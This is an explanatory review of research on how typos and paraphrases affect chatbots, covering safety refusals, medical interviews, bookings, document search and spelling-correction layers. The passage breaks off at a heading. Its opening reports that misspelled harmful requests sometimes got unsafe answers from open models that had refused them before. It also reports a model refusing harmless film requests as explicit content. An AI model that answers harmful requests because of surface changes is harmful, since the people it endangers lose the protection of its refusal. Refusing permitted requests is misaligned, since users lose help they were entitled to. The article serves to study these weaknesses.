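Developers train chatbots to refuse requests that could help someone cause harm. Ideally, a chatbot would make the same decision however the request is worded or spelled. In *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by sending several open models harmful requests with typos, paraphrases and other realistic changes that kept the meaning.

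The changes led the models to refuse some requests they had previously answered unsafely, and to give unsafe answers to some they had previously refused.

A single refusal rate can hide this instability because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 10 of 200 requests switch from a refusal to an unsafe answer and another 10 switch from an answer to a refusal, the rate stays the same, but the new refusals do not prevent the harm that the new unsafe answers might cause.

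Some answers changed when Hu and colleagues repeated identical questions, so some decisions, particularly on borderline requests, would probably change even without typos. The share of decisions that change after a typo is therefore informative only if compared with the share that change when the same clean request is repeated. Zinjad and colleagues conclude that current safety training is fragile and depends on context. This is plausible for the open models they tested, but it does not establish how often a commercial assistant would fail.

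These tests used harmful requests, so they also don't show how typos affect legitimate questions that resemble harmful ones. A parent who asks how many tablets would be dangerous for a toddler needs an answer quickly. If a misspelling makes the question look more suspicious and the model refuses, the refusal could cause harm. Testing this would require clean and misspelled versions of questions that a model should answer.

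Many chatbots also rely on separate filters or monitors, which can be less tolerant of typos than the model itself.

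## Evidence from whole conversations and complete dialogue systems

Tests that send a model a single misspelled question leave out the rest of the conversation, as well as the safety filter. These tests can overstate the harm, because in a conversation the chatbot can ask what the user meant and the user can correct a misunderstanding. They can also understate it, because an uncorrected error can affect every later answer.

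Suppose the chatbot misreads a message because of an input error with probability p, and someone then corrects the misreading with probability r. If the messages are independent, the chance that a conversation of n messages contains at least one uncorrected misreading is:

1 − [1 − p(1 − r)]ⁿ

If the chance of misreading each message (p) is 2% and messages are independent, the chance that a ten-message conversation contains at least one uncorrected misreading is 18% when nobody corrects anything. It falls to 4% when the share of misreadings that someone corrects (r) is four in five. Real messages aren't independent, since a later one may repeat the lost fact or build on the mistake. Single-question tests give a rough estimate of p but can't measure r.

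### The patient who typed "por"

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation*, describe a conversation in which a chatbot seems to have missed a symptom because of a misspelling. They built chatbots that interview people about depression. Fourteen volunteers, four of them without depression, each talked to four chatbots, three of which ran on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. One of these three asked a patient about sleep and mentioned "poor sleep quality" as a possible problem. The patient replied, "My sleep quality is por." The chatbot answered "Okay, I understand" and moved on to diet and weight.

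Chen and colleagues believe that the chatbot would have asked for more detail if the patient had spelled "poor" correctly. When they asked ChatGPT to list all the patient's symptoms, the list did not include poor sleep. A doctor who relied on such a list would have missed the symptom. The patient had little chance to correct the error, because the chatbot's reply, "Okay, I understand", gave no sign of a misunderstanding.

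The missing follow-up question is weak evidence on its own. All three chatbots were instructed to ask in-depth questions, but only 25% to 33% of their questions were follow-ups, so the chatbot might have given the same reply to "poor". The incomplete list is better evidence, although the researchers don't report asking for it again with the spelling corrected. The chatbots also had a larger problem, which was that they judged the severity of depression correctly in only 18% to 56% of cases, while guessing among the four levels would be right about 25% of the time.

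The original conversation was probably in Chinese, since the fourth chatbot was trained on Chinese dialogues and the paper's lists of patients' expressions are translated from Chinese. "Por" may therefore be an English substitute for a different error, in which case the example isn't evidence of how the model handles "por" itself.

This is a single case with a model from 2023. It shows that a chatbot can omit a symptom from its account of a conversation without warning the patient, but not how often this happens or whether a current model would do the same. Finding out would require comparing many pairs of conversations that differ only in the spelling of one answer. Gourabathina and colleagues found that presenting misspelled medical cases as conversations made little difference to diagnosis, but their case descriptions were fixed, so there was no patient to notice a misunderstanding and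 object.

### Bookings and other tasks

A task-oriented system carries out a request instead of just answering a question. It has to identify the intent, such as booking a train, and details such as the destination, date and time. It keeps a record of these details, the dialogue state, and updates it as the conversation continues.

Small losses of accuracy add up in a task such as making a booking, because one wrong detail can spoil the whole task. If a system gets each of five details right 98% of the time, independently, it gets all five right in 90% of bookings. If typing errors lower the figure for each detail to 95%, it gets only 77% of bookings completely right. Some misspelled details are easier to recover than others, since "Thrusday" can only be one of seven days, but a misspelled surname could look like a real surname that the system has never seen.

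Before 2025, researchers were still working out how to add realistic errors to the clean dialogues used in testing. *Speak & Spell* (2024) proposed using a language model to generate sound-alike errors, so that systems could learn to track the dialogue state correctly despite speech recognition mistakes. *CoPrUS* (2024) added three types of miscommunication to benchmark dialogues and described error recovery in complete task-oriented systems as understudied.

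Later work has tested how well models find names in text with typos, a skill that a booking system needs to pick out a destination. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collected more than 40,000 typos from Wikipedia's edit history and measured their effect in six languages. All the models did worse on text with errors. BLOOM and Falcon, which generate text one token at a time as chatbots do, were more vulnerable than other designs, especially when finding names. But Wikipedia's edit history contained few misspelled names, so the researchers produced the errors for that test in other ways. BLOOM and Falcon are also several years old, and finding a name is only one step towards a correct booking.

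A better test would let users answer "no, Thursday" when the system repeats the wrong date, then count the correct bookings at the end of the conversation.

### When document search finds the wrong page

Many chatbots search documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A typo can make that search return the wrong documents, even if the model could have read the misspelled word.

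The two main search methods are word matching and dense retrieval. BM25, a standard word-matching method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. If a user types "amoxicilin", that word doesn't match pages that spell the drug correctly, and the query's other words, such as "dose" and "child", also occur on pages about other drugs. Dense retrieval turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and looks for similar lists. It can match different words with related meanings, but a misspelling may change the list for the whole query. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval* (2024), a survey, cites work on typos in dense retrieval from 2021 onwards.

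Perçin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level*, tested the search and the model separately and then together to find out which part of the system fails. They used four search methods, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of questions. To create typos, they replaced letters with ones from neighbouring keys in 10% or 25% of the words. They left very common words unchanged, so every typo was in a word likely to matter for the search.

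Without any documents, the models did much worse on misspelled questions. When the researchers supplied the right documents, the models mostly recovered, especially when only 10% of words had typos. In the complete system, the quality of the final answers correlated more strongly with search quality than with the model's own sensitivity to typos. The table gives these correlations for Llama-3.1-8B paired with BGE, a dense search method. The first figure in each cell is for typos in 10% of words and the second for 25%.

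| Change in the final answer, compared with the change in: | General questions | Biomedical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | 0.35 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Model's answer without documents | 0.08 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.10 |
| Model's answer with the right documents | 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.12 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.40, accounts for only 16% of the variation in the final answers. One likely reason is that losing a document does no harm when the model can answer without it or another document contains the answer.

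Word matching tolerated typos better than dense retrieval did. A misspelled word usually matches nothing, but the correctly spelled words in the query still match as before. This would probably not help a user who misspells the only informative word.

In *QE-RAG*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a complete system on misspelled queries. They put errors into 20% or 40% of the questions from six collections. The system gave three documents to one of two models, Llama3-8B or Qwen2-7B. Answers were scored by F1, which measures how closely an answer's words match those of a reference answer and penalizes both extra and missing words. Averaged over the collections and both models, F1 was 41.8 with clean questions, 38.0 when 20% contained errors and 34.4 when 40% did.

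These averages understate the loss on the corrupted questions because most of the questions were clean. If only the corrupted questions lost points, their average loss was (41.8 − 38.0) / 0.2, or 19 points, which would cut their score nearly in half. The 40% version gives almost the same estimate. However, the errors were much denser than in ordinary typing, since the program selected each word of a corrupted question with a probability of 30%, and the questions averaged between 7 and 16 words.

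When 20% of the questions contained errors, a method that searches once lost 3.8 points. A method that adds the model's first answer to the query and searches again still lost 3.2. If the first answer is about the wrong thing, the second search starts from the same mistake.

Zhang and colleagues also separated the harm to the search from the harm to the model's reading. On two of the collections, they gave the models either the clean or the misspelled question, with documents found using either version. Answers improved when the clean question was used only for the search or shown only to the model, and improved most when it was used for both. A correction layer that fixes the message only after the search would therefore leave some of the harm.

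Some newer systems let the model decide whether to search, so a typo can also do harm by affecting that decision. In *How You Ask Matters!*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods. In one, the system searches when the model's token probabilities suggest it is unsure. In the other, the model writes its own search queries while it reasons. With the second method and a search based on word matching, the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ correctly answered 63.4% of clean questions and 50.6% of misspelled ones. These questions required facts from several documents. The table shows results on the same collection with dense retrieval, including results for questions that people had reworded.

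| Model and method | Original | Misspelled | Reworded by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, searches when unsure | 37.6% | 23.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, writes its own queries | 20.2% | 9.8% | 12.1% |
| QwQ-32B, searches when unsure | 26.6% | 21.0% | 20.0% |
| QwQ-32B, writes its own queries | 59.2% | 45.8% | 43.4% |

The misspellings were again severe. In the paper's example, "Who is the child of the director of film" becomes "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme". Rewording did more harm than misspelling in three of the four rows. This comparison is rough because people reworded only 100 questions from each collection, while the misspelled versions covered 500.

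With spelling errors, the systems skipped a search they needed in up to 9.4% of cases. They also searched a different number of times, as they did after other changes of wording or grammar. When QwQ wrote its own queries for these questions, the number of searches changed by an average of 79% after misspelling and by 78% to 88% after the other changes, so correcting spelling alone would not make such a system predictable.

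### Different answers to the same request

Typos can change a chatbot's answer even when no answer is right or wrong. Lacalamita (2026) examined this in *PARSE*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, using 200 requests for film recommendations. GPT-4o-mini, the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-7B each recommended ten films for every request, both with and without typos.

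With typos, the models tended to recommend better-known films. Lacalamita measured a film's popularity by the logarithm of its number of IMDb votes. A rise of Δ in the average logarithm multiplies the typical number of votes by e^Δ. The table converts his results into percentages, with brackets around changes too small to distinguish from zero.

| Change to the request | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek-7B |
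|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled letters | (+1%) | +18% | (−7%) |
| Swapped letters | +7% | +17% | (+10%) |
| Missing letters | +7% | +39% | (+2%) |
| Neighbouring keys | +9% | +49% | (+5%) |
| Shuffled letters inside words | +18% | +175% | +55% |
| Extra or missing spaces | +16% | +394% | +88% |

No kind of typo significantly changed the average rating of the films GPT-4o-mini recommended, so checking only the films' quality would have missed the shift. Lacalamita suggests that a model falls back on safe, popular choices when it can't tell what the user wants. This fits the results, but he did not test it directly.

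The noise was again far above everyday levels. Most typo types changed about 60% of the letters in 15% of the words, and the shuffling affected every word of four or more letters. For GPT-4o-mini, a 9% rise in votes is only slightly larger than the typical variation between repeated runs of the same clean request, so an individual user would hardly notice it.

Typos sometimes changed how the model treated the request. Llama 3.2 returned a usable list for all 200 clean requests but failed on 71 of the 1,200 misspelled ones. Most of the failures in the sample Lacalamita read were refusals, including replies that the model could not recommend explicit content. Another reply suggested there might be "a bit of a language barrier or typo in your message". The language barrier is a guess about the writer, but one reply doesn't show that typos regularly lead to such assumptions.

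Lacalamita also tried to separate the effects of spelling and dialect by rewriting the requests with seven grammatical features found in varieties of English, such as leaving out "is" in "She is happy". These raised the typical number of votes by 12% to 19% in Llama 3.2 and by at most 5% in GPT-4o-mini, with no detectable increase in DeepSeek-7B. The effects were mostly smaller than those of typos, but each feature changed only a word or two, so the comparison doesn't show whether a misspelled word affects the answer more than a dialect form does.

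Each request also included a mood, and a name that suggested the writer's gender and country. Typos had much the same effect regardless of mood, gender or country. Of 54 statistical tests for a difference, three were significant at the 5% level, which is about as many as chance would produce.

In a second experiment, the models judged whether it was acceptable to share information about students. Typos and dialect rewrites both made the ratings more restrictive. However, some of the rewrites may have changed the question. In one, GPT-4o-mini turned "share" into "spill the tea on", which means to gossip, so a stricter rating could be reasonable.

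These measurements don't cover the tone or length of a reply. Jang and colleagues compared whole answers using a similarity score, where 1 means identical meaning. When QwQ wrote its own search queries for the multi-document questions, its answers to the original and misspelled versions averaged 0.50, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the other changes to the question. Misspelling therefore changed the answers slightly more than rewording did, but the score doesn't measure whether they became shorter, simpler or more condescending.

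### Evidence from chatbots in use

None of the experiments in this section used records from a chatbot in everyday service. Chen and colleagues came closest, with real patients on a research website. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compares how people write to AI assistants and to human agents, described the research on input noise as conflicting and noted that no study had specifically examined how these differences in writing affect the assistants' performance.

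Conversation logs could show how often a typo changes the reply, how often the chatbot asks what the user meant and how often the user then corrects it. People who make many errors may also ask different questions, so comparing messages with and without typos would not isolate the effect of the typos. Developers could instead correct the typo in a recorded message and generate the reply again. This works for only one reply, because the user's next recorded message may not fit the new reply. Measuring the effect on a whole conversation requires a trial in which people respond to the chatbot's actual replies.

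## How correction layers work and when they can help

A correction layer has to identify which words in a message are wrong and infer what the user meant, usually without confirmation from the user. Whether it improves a chatbot's answers depends on how often it repairs messages, how often it damages them, and how much each affects the answers. The table compares four designs, which differ mainly in the information they use.

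| Design | What it uses | When it changes a word | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | A list of valid words | The word isn't listed, but a listed word is one or two edits away | Misses real-word errors and changes unfamiliar names |
| Keyword matching | A short list of important terms | The word is similar enough to a listed term | Changes a correct word that resembles a listed term |
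| Noisy channel | Frequencies of words and of typing errors, often with neighbouring words | Another word is more probable by a set margin | Replaces rare words with common ones |
| Rewriting by a language model | The whole message and an instruction | The model writes something different | Rewrites text that was right |

### Dictionary lookup

The program looks up each word of the message in a dictionary. If a word is missing, the program collects the dictionary words within a maximum edit distance and picks the closest.

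Trying every possible edit is slow because more than 300 strings lie within one edit of a six-letter word, and tens of thousands within two. A program called SymSpell avoids most of this work by only deleting letters. It stores each dictionary word along with shortened versions of it, then shortens the typed word in the same way and looks for matches. For example, deleting the "l" from the typo "prednisolne" gives "prednisone", and deleting the second "o" from "prednisolone" gives "prednisolne", so SymSpell finds both drugs.

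A maximum edit distance of 1 misses "byopsi" for "biopsy", but a maximum of 2 brings in many more wrong candidates. Some programs are also built on assumptions about where errors fall. *A UMLS-based spell checker for natural language processing in vaccine safety* describes a medical tool, GSPELL, whose suggestions are usually wrong if the error is in a word's first or last letter. It would probably fail to correct "byopsi", which ends in the wrong letter.

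The choice of dictionary matters just as much. A small dictionary lacks new drug names and slang, so the program treats them as errors. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *MLM-based typographical error correction of unstructured medical texts for named entity recognition*, built a medical dictionary from the abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. Even after they excluded words that occurred fewer than 20 times, it contained 2,370,526 words. A dictionary that large probably also contains common misspellings, which the program then accepts as correct. Shah and de Melo (2020), in *Correcting the Autocorrect*, warn of this problem with dictionaries built from social media, where "seperate" is common enough to be mistaken for a correct spelling.

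Dictionary lookup can't catch real-word errors, which are misspellings that form another valid word. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) cites older studies in which these made up 25% to 40% of spelling errors, so dictionary lookup could have repaired at most 60% to 75% of the errors. The share of real-word errors may be higher in messages from phones, because autocorrect removes many non-words and, as Shah and de Melo point out, creates real-word errors. A second dictionary-based corrector that runs after the phone's autocorrect may find little left to fix.

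### Matching against a keyword list

Keyword correction looks only for terms that matter, such as drugs and symptoms. Suitable lists of these terms often exist already. *Matching health information seekers' queries to medical terms*, for example, describes health websites that organise their pages with controlled vocabularies.

The program compares a typed word with each listed term and accepts the best match above a threshold. One common measure divides the edit distance d by the length of the longer word:

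similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer word)

A fixed similarity threshold is stricter for short names than for long ones. With a threshold of 0.85, the program misses a one-letter error in "Advil" because the similarity is only 0.80, but it matches a fourteen-letter name with two wrong letters because the similarity is 0.86.

The program can also change correct words. "Station" is one letter longer than "statin", a type of cholesterol drug, and their similarity is 0.86, so the program would change "I felt ill at the station" to "I felt ill at the statin". Skipping every word found in a general dictionary prevents this, but it also leaves a drug name uncorrected when the user mistypes it as an ordinary word.

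An incomplete list is more dangerous. Suppose the list includes quinine, a malaria drug, but not quinidine, a heart drug, and the program accepts matches within two edits. A user who spells "quinidine" correctly would get an answer about quinine.

Lee and colleagues describe an earlier system for drug searches that found candidates by sound and ranked them by edit distance. Without correction, the search missed about 17.5% of the results. But while someone searching a drug database can see which drug the results are about, a chatbot's user may not notice that the correction layer has substituted another drug if the answer never names it.

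### Two drugs at the same distance

"Prednisolne" is one edit from "prednisone", which has no "l", and one edit from "prednisolone", which has a second "o", so edit distance doesn't distinguish them. The similarity formula gives different values, 0.909 for "prednisone" and 0.917 for "prednisolone", but only because "prednisolone" is longer. A program that always picked the higher value would choose "prednisolone" for a reason unrelated to what the user meant.

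Both drugs are steroids, and the body converts prednisone into prednisolone, so confusing them often does limited harm. Other pairs are more dangerous. The official US list of confusable drug names, which the Institute for Safe Medication Practices publishes together with its own additions (ISMP, 2023), includes cyclosporine, which suppresses the immune system after an organ transplant, and cycloserine, an antibiotic for tuberculosis. "Cyclosprine" is one edit from each. The similarity values are again 0.917 and 0.909, but here the wrong choice produces advice about an unrelated drug.

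People confuse similar drug names even when they are printed correctly. The US drug regulator, the FDA, started a project in 2001 to evaluate reports of these mix-ups. It recommends capitalizing the letters that differ, as in cycloSERINE and cycloSPORINE. ISMP describes the evidence for this as mixed but considers it good enough to act on. A correction layer that offered the user both names could capitalize them the same way.

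### The noisy-channel method

To choose between candidates at the same distance, a program can ask which word the user most probably meant. The noisy-channel method treats the typed text x as a distorted version of an intended word w. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate:

P(w | x) = P(x | w) × P(w) / P(x)

P(x), the probability of the typed string, is the same for every candidate word w, so the program only has to find the w that maximises P(w) × P(x | w). P(w) measures how common the word is. P(x | w) is the probability that someone who meant w would type x, which programmers estimate by counting slips in lists of real errors. For instance, they divide the number of times people typed "c" for "ct" by the number of times "ct" should have appeared.

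Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, introduced an early version. Jurafsky and Martin use its error counts, with newer word frequencies, to correct "acress":

| Candidate | P(x given w) | P(w) | Product × 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| across | 0.0000093 | 0.000299 | 2.8 |
| actress | 0.000117 | 0.0000231 | 2.7 |
| acres, extra "s" at the end | 0.0000321 | 0.0000318 | 1.0 |
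| acres, extra "s" before the end | 0.0000342 | 0.0000318 | 1.0 |
| access | 0.000000209 | 0.0000916 | 0.019 |

For the misspelling "acress", the program ranks "across" narrowly above "actress" because "across" is thirteen times as common. But the writer meant "actress", since the phrase was "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour". When the program also considers the words on either side, "actress" becomes about 2,000 times as probable as "across".

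The same calculation works for "prednisolne" with rough numbers. In the phone-typing study by Palin and colleagues, omissions were three times as common as insertions, so suppose that dropping the "o" from "prednisolone" is three times as likely as adding an "l" to "prednisone". Suppose also that prednisone appears four times as often as prednisolone in American text, and a quarter as often in British text.

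| Candidate | Slip | Relative P(x given w) | Product, American frequencies | Product, British frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prednisone | extra "l" | 1 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| prednisolone | missing "o" | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × 4 = 12 |

With these numbers, the same typo is corrected to a different drug depending on where the word counts come from. The American result is also close, at 4 to 3, but a program that always takes the top candidate would pass on "prednisone" as if it were certain.

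Context helps less here than it did with "acress", because the two steroids treat many of the same conditions. It should work better for "cyclosprine", where "kidney transplant" or "tuberculosis" in the message would show which drug the user meant. But a user who asks only "What is the usual dose of cyclosprine?" gives no such clue.

Several medical correctors use context. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2015), in *Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Consumer-Generated Content on Health Care*, designed one for patients' own posts. Lee and colleagues took candidates from SymSpell and ranked them with a weighted score:

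final score = λ × (frequency score) + (1 − λ) × (context score)

The context score comes from hiding the suspect word and having a language model predict it from the rest of the sentence. On artificial typos, adding context improved a combined measure of precision and recall by about 5% in research abstracts and 9% in lung-cancer pathology records.

The noisy-channel method can also correct real-word errors, but it has to treat every word as possibly wrong. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "two of thew". "Thew" is a rare word for muscular strength, but the writer probably meant "the". If one word in 20 is a typo, "the" is about 35 times as likely as "thew". If the chance of each typo falls in proportion to the overall rate, "thew" becomes more likely once fewer than about one word in 670 is a typo. The same program should therefore intervene less for a careful typist than for a careless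 one.

Without such caution, it tends to replace rare but correct words, such as names, with common ones. Jurafsky and Martin describe systems that change a word only if the alternative is more probable by a set margin θ:

log P(w | x) − log P(x | x) > θ

P(x | x) is the probability that the user meant exactly what they typed. A higher margin θ prevents false corrections but leaves more errors in place. Requiring a similar margin between the two best candidates would stop the program from choosing prednisone at odds of 4 to 3.

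### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can correct the whole message at once, using all of its context. It needs no dictionary or error counts, only an instruction such as "correct the spelling and change nothing else". But this instruction replaces the numerical threshold, and models often change more than it allows.

Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, compared models' corrections of essays by learners of English with those of human annotators. Precision is the share of a model's changes that matched the annotators', and recall is the share of the annotators' corrections that the model made. When simply asked to fix grammar and spelling, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had a precision of 45.3% and a recall of 46.9%, so more than half of its changes were ones the annotators had not made. Telling it to make minimal edits and not paraphrase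 raised precision to 56.4% but lowered recall to 27.6%. Across the seven models in the study, this instruction lowered recall by 6 to 22 percentage points.

The best result came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a separate set of essays, its precision was 53% with the simple instruction and 82% when it used a longer, carefully tuned instruction and processed fifteen sentences at a time. Even then, more than one in six of its changes differed from the annotators' corrections. Some of these were probably harmless, such as an optional comma, and the essays contained many grammatical errors that a chatbot could ignore. The figures therefore suggest that models tend to change too much, but they don't measure how often a model would alter the meaning of a question.

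The models changed fewer sentences when they processed many together. Qwen3-8B left 44% of sentences unchanged when it received them one at a time and 81% when it received 120 together. A chatbot usually receives one message at a time, so it can't easily use this effect. Karpo and Chernodub suggest adding unrelated faulty sentences and discarding their corrections, but they did not test this.

Another safeguard is to generate several corrections and keep only the edits that most of them share, as Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) propose in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*. With eight corrections from Qwen3-8B, this method reached 73.8% precision on the same test set, but the model has to run eight times for every message. The method also can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time, for example if it always changes "prednisolne"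 to "prednisone" instead of "prednisolone".

Researchers usually combine precision P and recall R into one score that gives precision more weight:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Gunathilake, Karunarathna and colleagues (2025), in *LMSpell*, explain the choice by saying that missing an error is better than making a wrong correction. They compared language models with older spelling programs in nine languages, not including English. In French, SymSpell scored 18.1 and Hunspell, a common dictionary-based program, scored 36.8. Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters, scored 87.2, and a version of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters scored 69.1. The comparison favours the language models because the researchers had trained them on about 5,000 sentences from the same collection of errors, while SymSpell and Hunspell had no such training. Still, the results suggest that even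 a very small language model can correct spelling well if it has been trained on similar errors.

A separate language model that corrects a chatbot's input will rarely recover a meaning the chatbot would have missed unless it is better than the chatbot's own model at working out what the user meant. It could still help document search and safety filters, which may depend more on exact spelling. Larger rewrites carry more risk, since Hu and colleagues found their largest losses when a language model condensed dictated questions.

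### Doses and other numbers

A dictionary can at least flag most typos in a long drug name, because the result isn't a word, but it will miss most typos in numbers, because a mistyped number is nearly always another valid number.

| Intended | Typed | Edits | Effect on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 mg | 500 mg | 1 | 10 times as much |
| 2.5 mg | 25 mg | 1 | 10 times as much |
| 15 mg | 51 mg | 1 swap | More than 3 times as much |
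| 50 mcg | 50 mg | 1 | 1,000 times as much |

A dictionary that accepts numbers accepts all of these, and it also accepts both "mg" and "mcg".

The noisy-channel method could in principle compare how common different doses are, but it would change correct but unusual doses into common ones. Jurafsky and Martin note that careful systems, including one from Google, never change numbers. This prevents false corrections but leaves every mistyped dose in the message.

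A program could instead compare the dose with the drug's usual range and ask the user about an implausible value. That would catch some tenfold errors but not all. Doctors prescribe prednisolone at both 5 mg and 50 mg a day, for example, so a slip from one to the other would pass. The check also depends on identifying the drug correctly, which is harder when the name is misspelled.

### When a correction layer pays off

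A layer improves average accuracy if it gains more from its repairs than it loses through false corrections. Let

- p be the share of messages with errors
- r be the share of those messages that the layer repairs
- g be the accuracy regained per repaired message
- f be the share of clean messages that the layer wrongly changes
- l be the accuracy lost per wrong change

Out of all messages, the layer repairs a share p·r and wrongly changes a share (1 − p)·f. Leaving aside wrong changes to messages that already contained errors, the change in average accuracy is

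p·r·g − (1 − p)·f·l

so the layer helps if p·r·g is greater than (1 − p)·f·l. To take an illustration, let p = 0.2, r = 0.8, g = 0.03 and l = 0.3. Of 1,000 messages, 200 contain errors and the layer repairs 160, which adds 160 × 0.03 = 4.8 right answers on average. If it wrongly changes 2% of the 800 clean messages, those 16 changes cost 16 × 0.3 = 4.8 right answers and cancel the gain exactly.

The result depends strongly on g, as the table shows with the other values unchanged.

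| Accuracy regained per repair (g) | Highest f before the layer does net harm | Net right answers per 1,000 messages when f is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | −3.2 |
| 0.03 | 2.0% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 6.7% | +11.2 |
| 0.30 | 20.0% | +43.2 |

Correcting an error can't regain more accuracy than was lost to it. For English questions with their numbers intact, that loss was usually a few points at most, so g is near the top of the table. If a layer in front of a document search regained the roughly 19 points per misspelled question implied by the results of Zhang, Sun and colleagues, it could wrongly change up to 12.7% of clean messages before doing net harm. Their test used unusually dense errors, however. The same layer could therefore be harmful in front of a strong model but useful in front of a search engine.

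Equivalently, the layer must make more than l/g repairs for every false correction. In the illustration this ratio is 10, so at least 91% of the messages the layer changes would have to be repairs. With g = 0.10, 75% would be enough. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82% precision lies between these values, but the comparison is loose because that precision was measured on individual edits, many of them grammatical, rather than on whole messages.

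Keeping f below 2% is harder than it sounds, because a message contains many words. If the program wrongly changes each correct word with probability e, independently, a clean message of n words suffers at least one false correction with probability

f = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

To raise false alarms in fewer than 2% of clean 20-word messages, a detector must wrongly flag fewer than about one correct word in 1,000. Shah and de Melo trained a program to detect real-word errors from context and tested it on text where about 16% of the words were wrong. In food reviews, 93% of the words it flagged were errors, and it found 89% of all the errors. These figures imply that it also flagged about 1.2% of the correct words, a rate that would produce a false alarm in 22% of clean 20-word messages. A developer could reduce false alarms with a stricter threshold, but the program would then miss more errors.

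The simple condition also leaves out messages in which the layer replaces a misspelling with the wrong word, such as changing "cyclosprine" to the name of a different drug. If this happened in 10% of misspelled messages and each case also lowered the chance of a right answer by 0.3, the layer would lose 20 × 0.3 = 6 right answers per 1,000 messages, more than the 4.8 it gained from all its repairs. The loss arises only if the chatbot would have done better with the original spelling, which is plausible when the rest of the message shows which drug the user meant.

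The loss l also depends on the subject, because a false correction in a drug name could make the whole answer wrong. Raising l from 0.3 to 0.9 lowers the highest acceptable f in the illustration from 2% to 0.7%. Developers of a medical chatbot would therefore need to measure these quantities separately for messages about medicines.

### Asking users to confirm and people to approve

A layer can make fewer false corrections if it suggests changes instead of making them. Momryk and Sabodashko, in *Model and methodology for the formation of intelligent human factor error management*, proposed such a design in 2026. It works in front of the language model and leaves the model itself unchanged:

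1. The program analyses the message for likely errors, including text typed in the wrong keyboard layout.
2. It suggests a correction, which the user accepts or rejects.
3. It records the type of error and the user's decision in a log.
4. When enough similar cases and confirmations accumulate, the program drafts a general rule. The paper gives 1,000 cases as an example threshold.
5. A developer approves, changes or rejects the rule before it applies to everyone.

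If users allow it, the system also keeps a personal profile and automatically repeats corrections they have already confirmed. The developer's review is meant to stop the system from treating slang as an error or learning false rules from automated accounts that confirm them in bulk. The paper recommends Bayesian estimates for the threshold when there are few cases, but it gives no formula.

Wrong-layout errors suit this design well, because a program can reverse them exactly and the user can recognise the result at once. The design works less well for an ambiguous misspelling such as "prednisolne". If 700 of 1,000 users who typed it meant prednisone and 300 meant prednisolone, always suggesting prednisone would offer the wrong drug to 300 users. Some of them might accept it, since a person who can't spell a drug's name may not notice that the suggestion is a different drug.

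Asking users to confirm corrections prevents some of the damage, which changes the break-even calculation. If users reject a share q of the false corrections, the loss falls to (1 − p)·f·(1 − q)·l. With q = 0.9, the layer in the illustration could suggest wrong changes to 20% of clean messages before average accuracy fell. But the formula doesn't count the annoyance of being interrupted on one clean message in five.

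To show the need for their design, Momryk and Sabodashko typed wrong-layout text and other errors into ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft's chatbot. They report that none reliably corrected wrong-layout text or remembered the correction in later sessions. Gemini sometimes identified the cause and offered a correction, while Claude recognised that the layout might be wrong but could not decode the phrase. They don't report how many messages they tried or how often each chatbot failed, so readers can't tell from these checks how common the problem is. They also rely partly on the chatbots' descriptions of themselves to explain the behaviour, which is weak evidence of how developers designed them.

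The researchers did not test the accuracy of their design, so nobody has measured how many errors it would repair, how many wrong suggestions users would accept, or whether the chatbot's answers would improve.

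## Trials of correction before the model answers

A correction layer can repair most of a message and still not improve the answer. Most researchers measure only how much of the intended text the layer restores, not whether the chatbot then answers better. A layer that scores well on single words can still leave errors in many messages. If it restores each misspelled word with a probability of 90%, independently, it fully repairs 73% of the messages that contain three misspelled words. At 67% per word, it fully repairs only 30%. When the layer misses a word, the answer may depend on that word or on none of the misspelled words.

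### How well language models restore text

In *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to correct sentences and had people judge the results. The judges accepted a correction if it removed the errors and kept the meaning, even if it changed the wording. They accepted 92.4% of 500 English sentences when the prompt contained only an instruction, and 94.6% when it also contained examples. For three sets of Chinese sentences, the rates ranged from 88.0% to 98.3%. The model was more likely to rephrase long sentences, often into more common expressions.

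Keeping the meaning is the right standard for a chatbot, which doesn't need the user's exact wording. But about one in 13 to 18 English sentences failed, and the figures don't distinguish errors the model left in place from changes of meaning. This distinction matters because a chatbot may understand a leftover misspelling, but it receives a different question if the correction changes the meaning.

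How well restoration works also depends on the language. In the comparison by Gunathilake and colleagues, the best score after training on about 5,000 sentences was 50.3 out of 100 in Bulgarian and 96.4 in Korean. They did not test whether the correction improved a chatbot's answers.

### Trials in which correction raised accuracy

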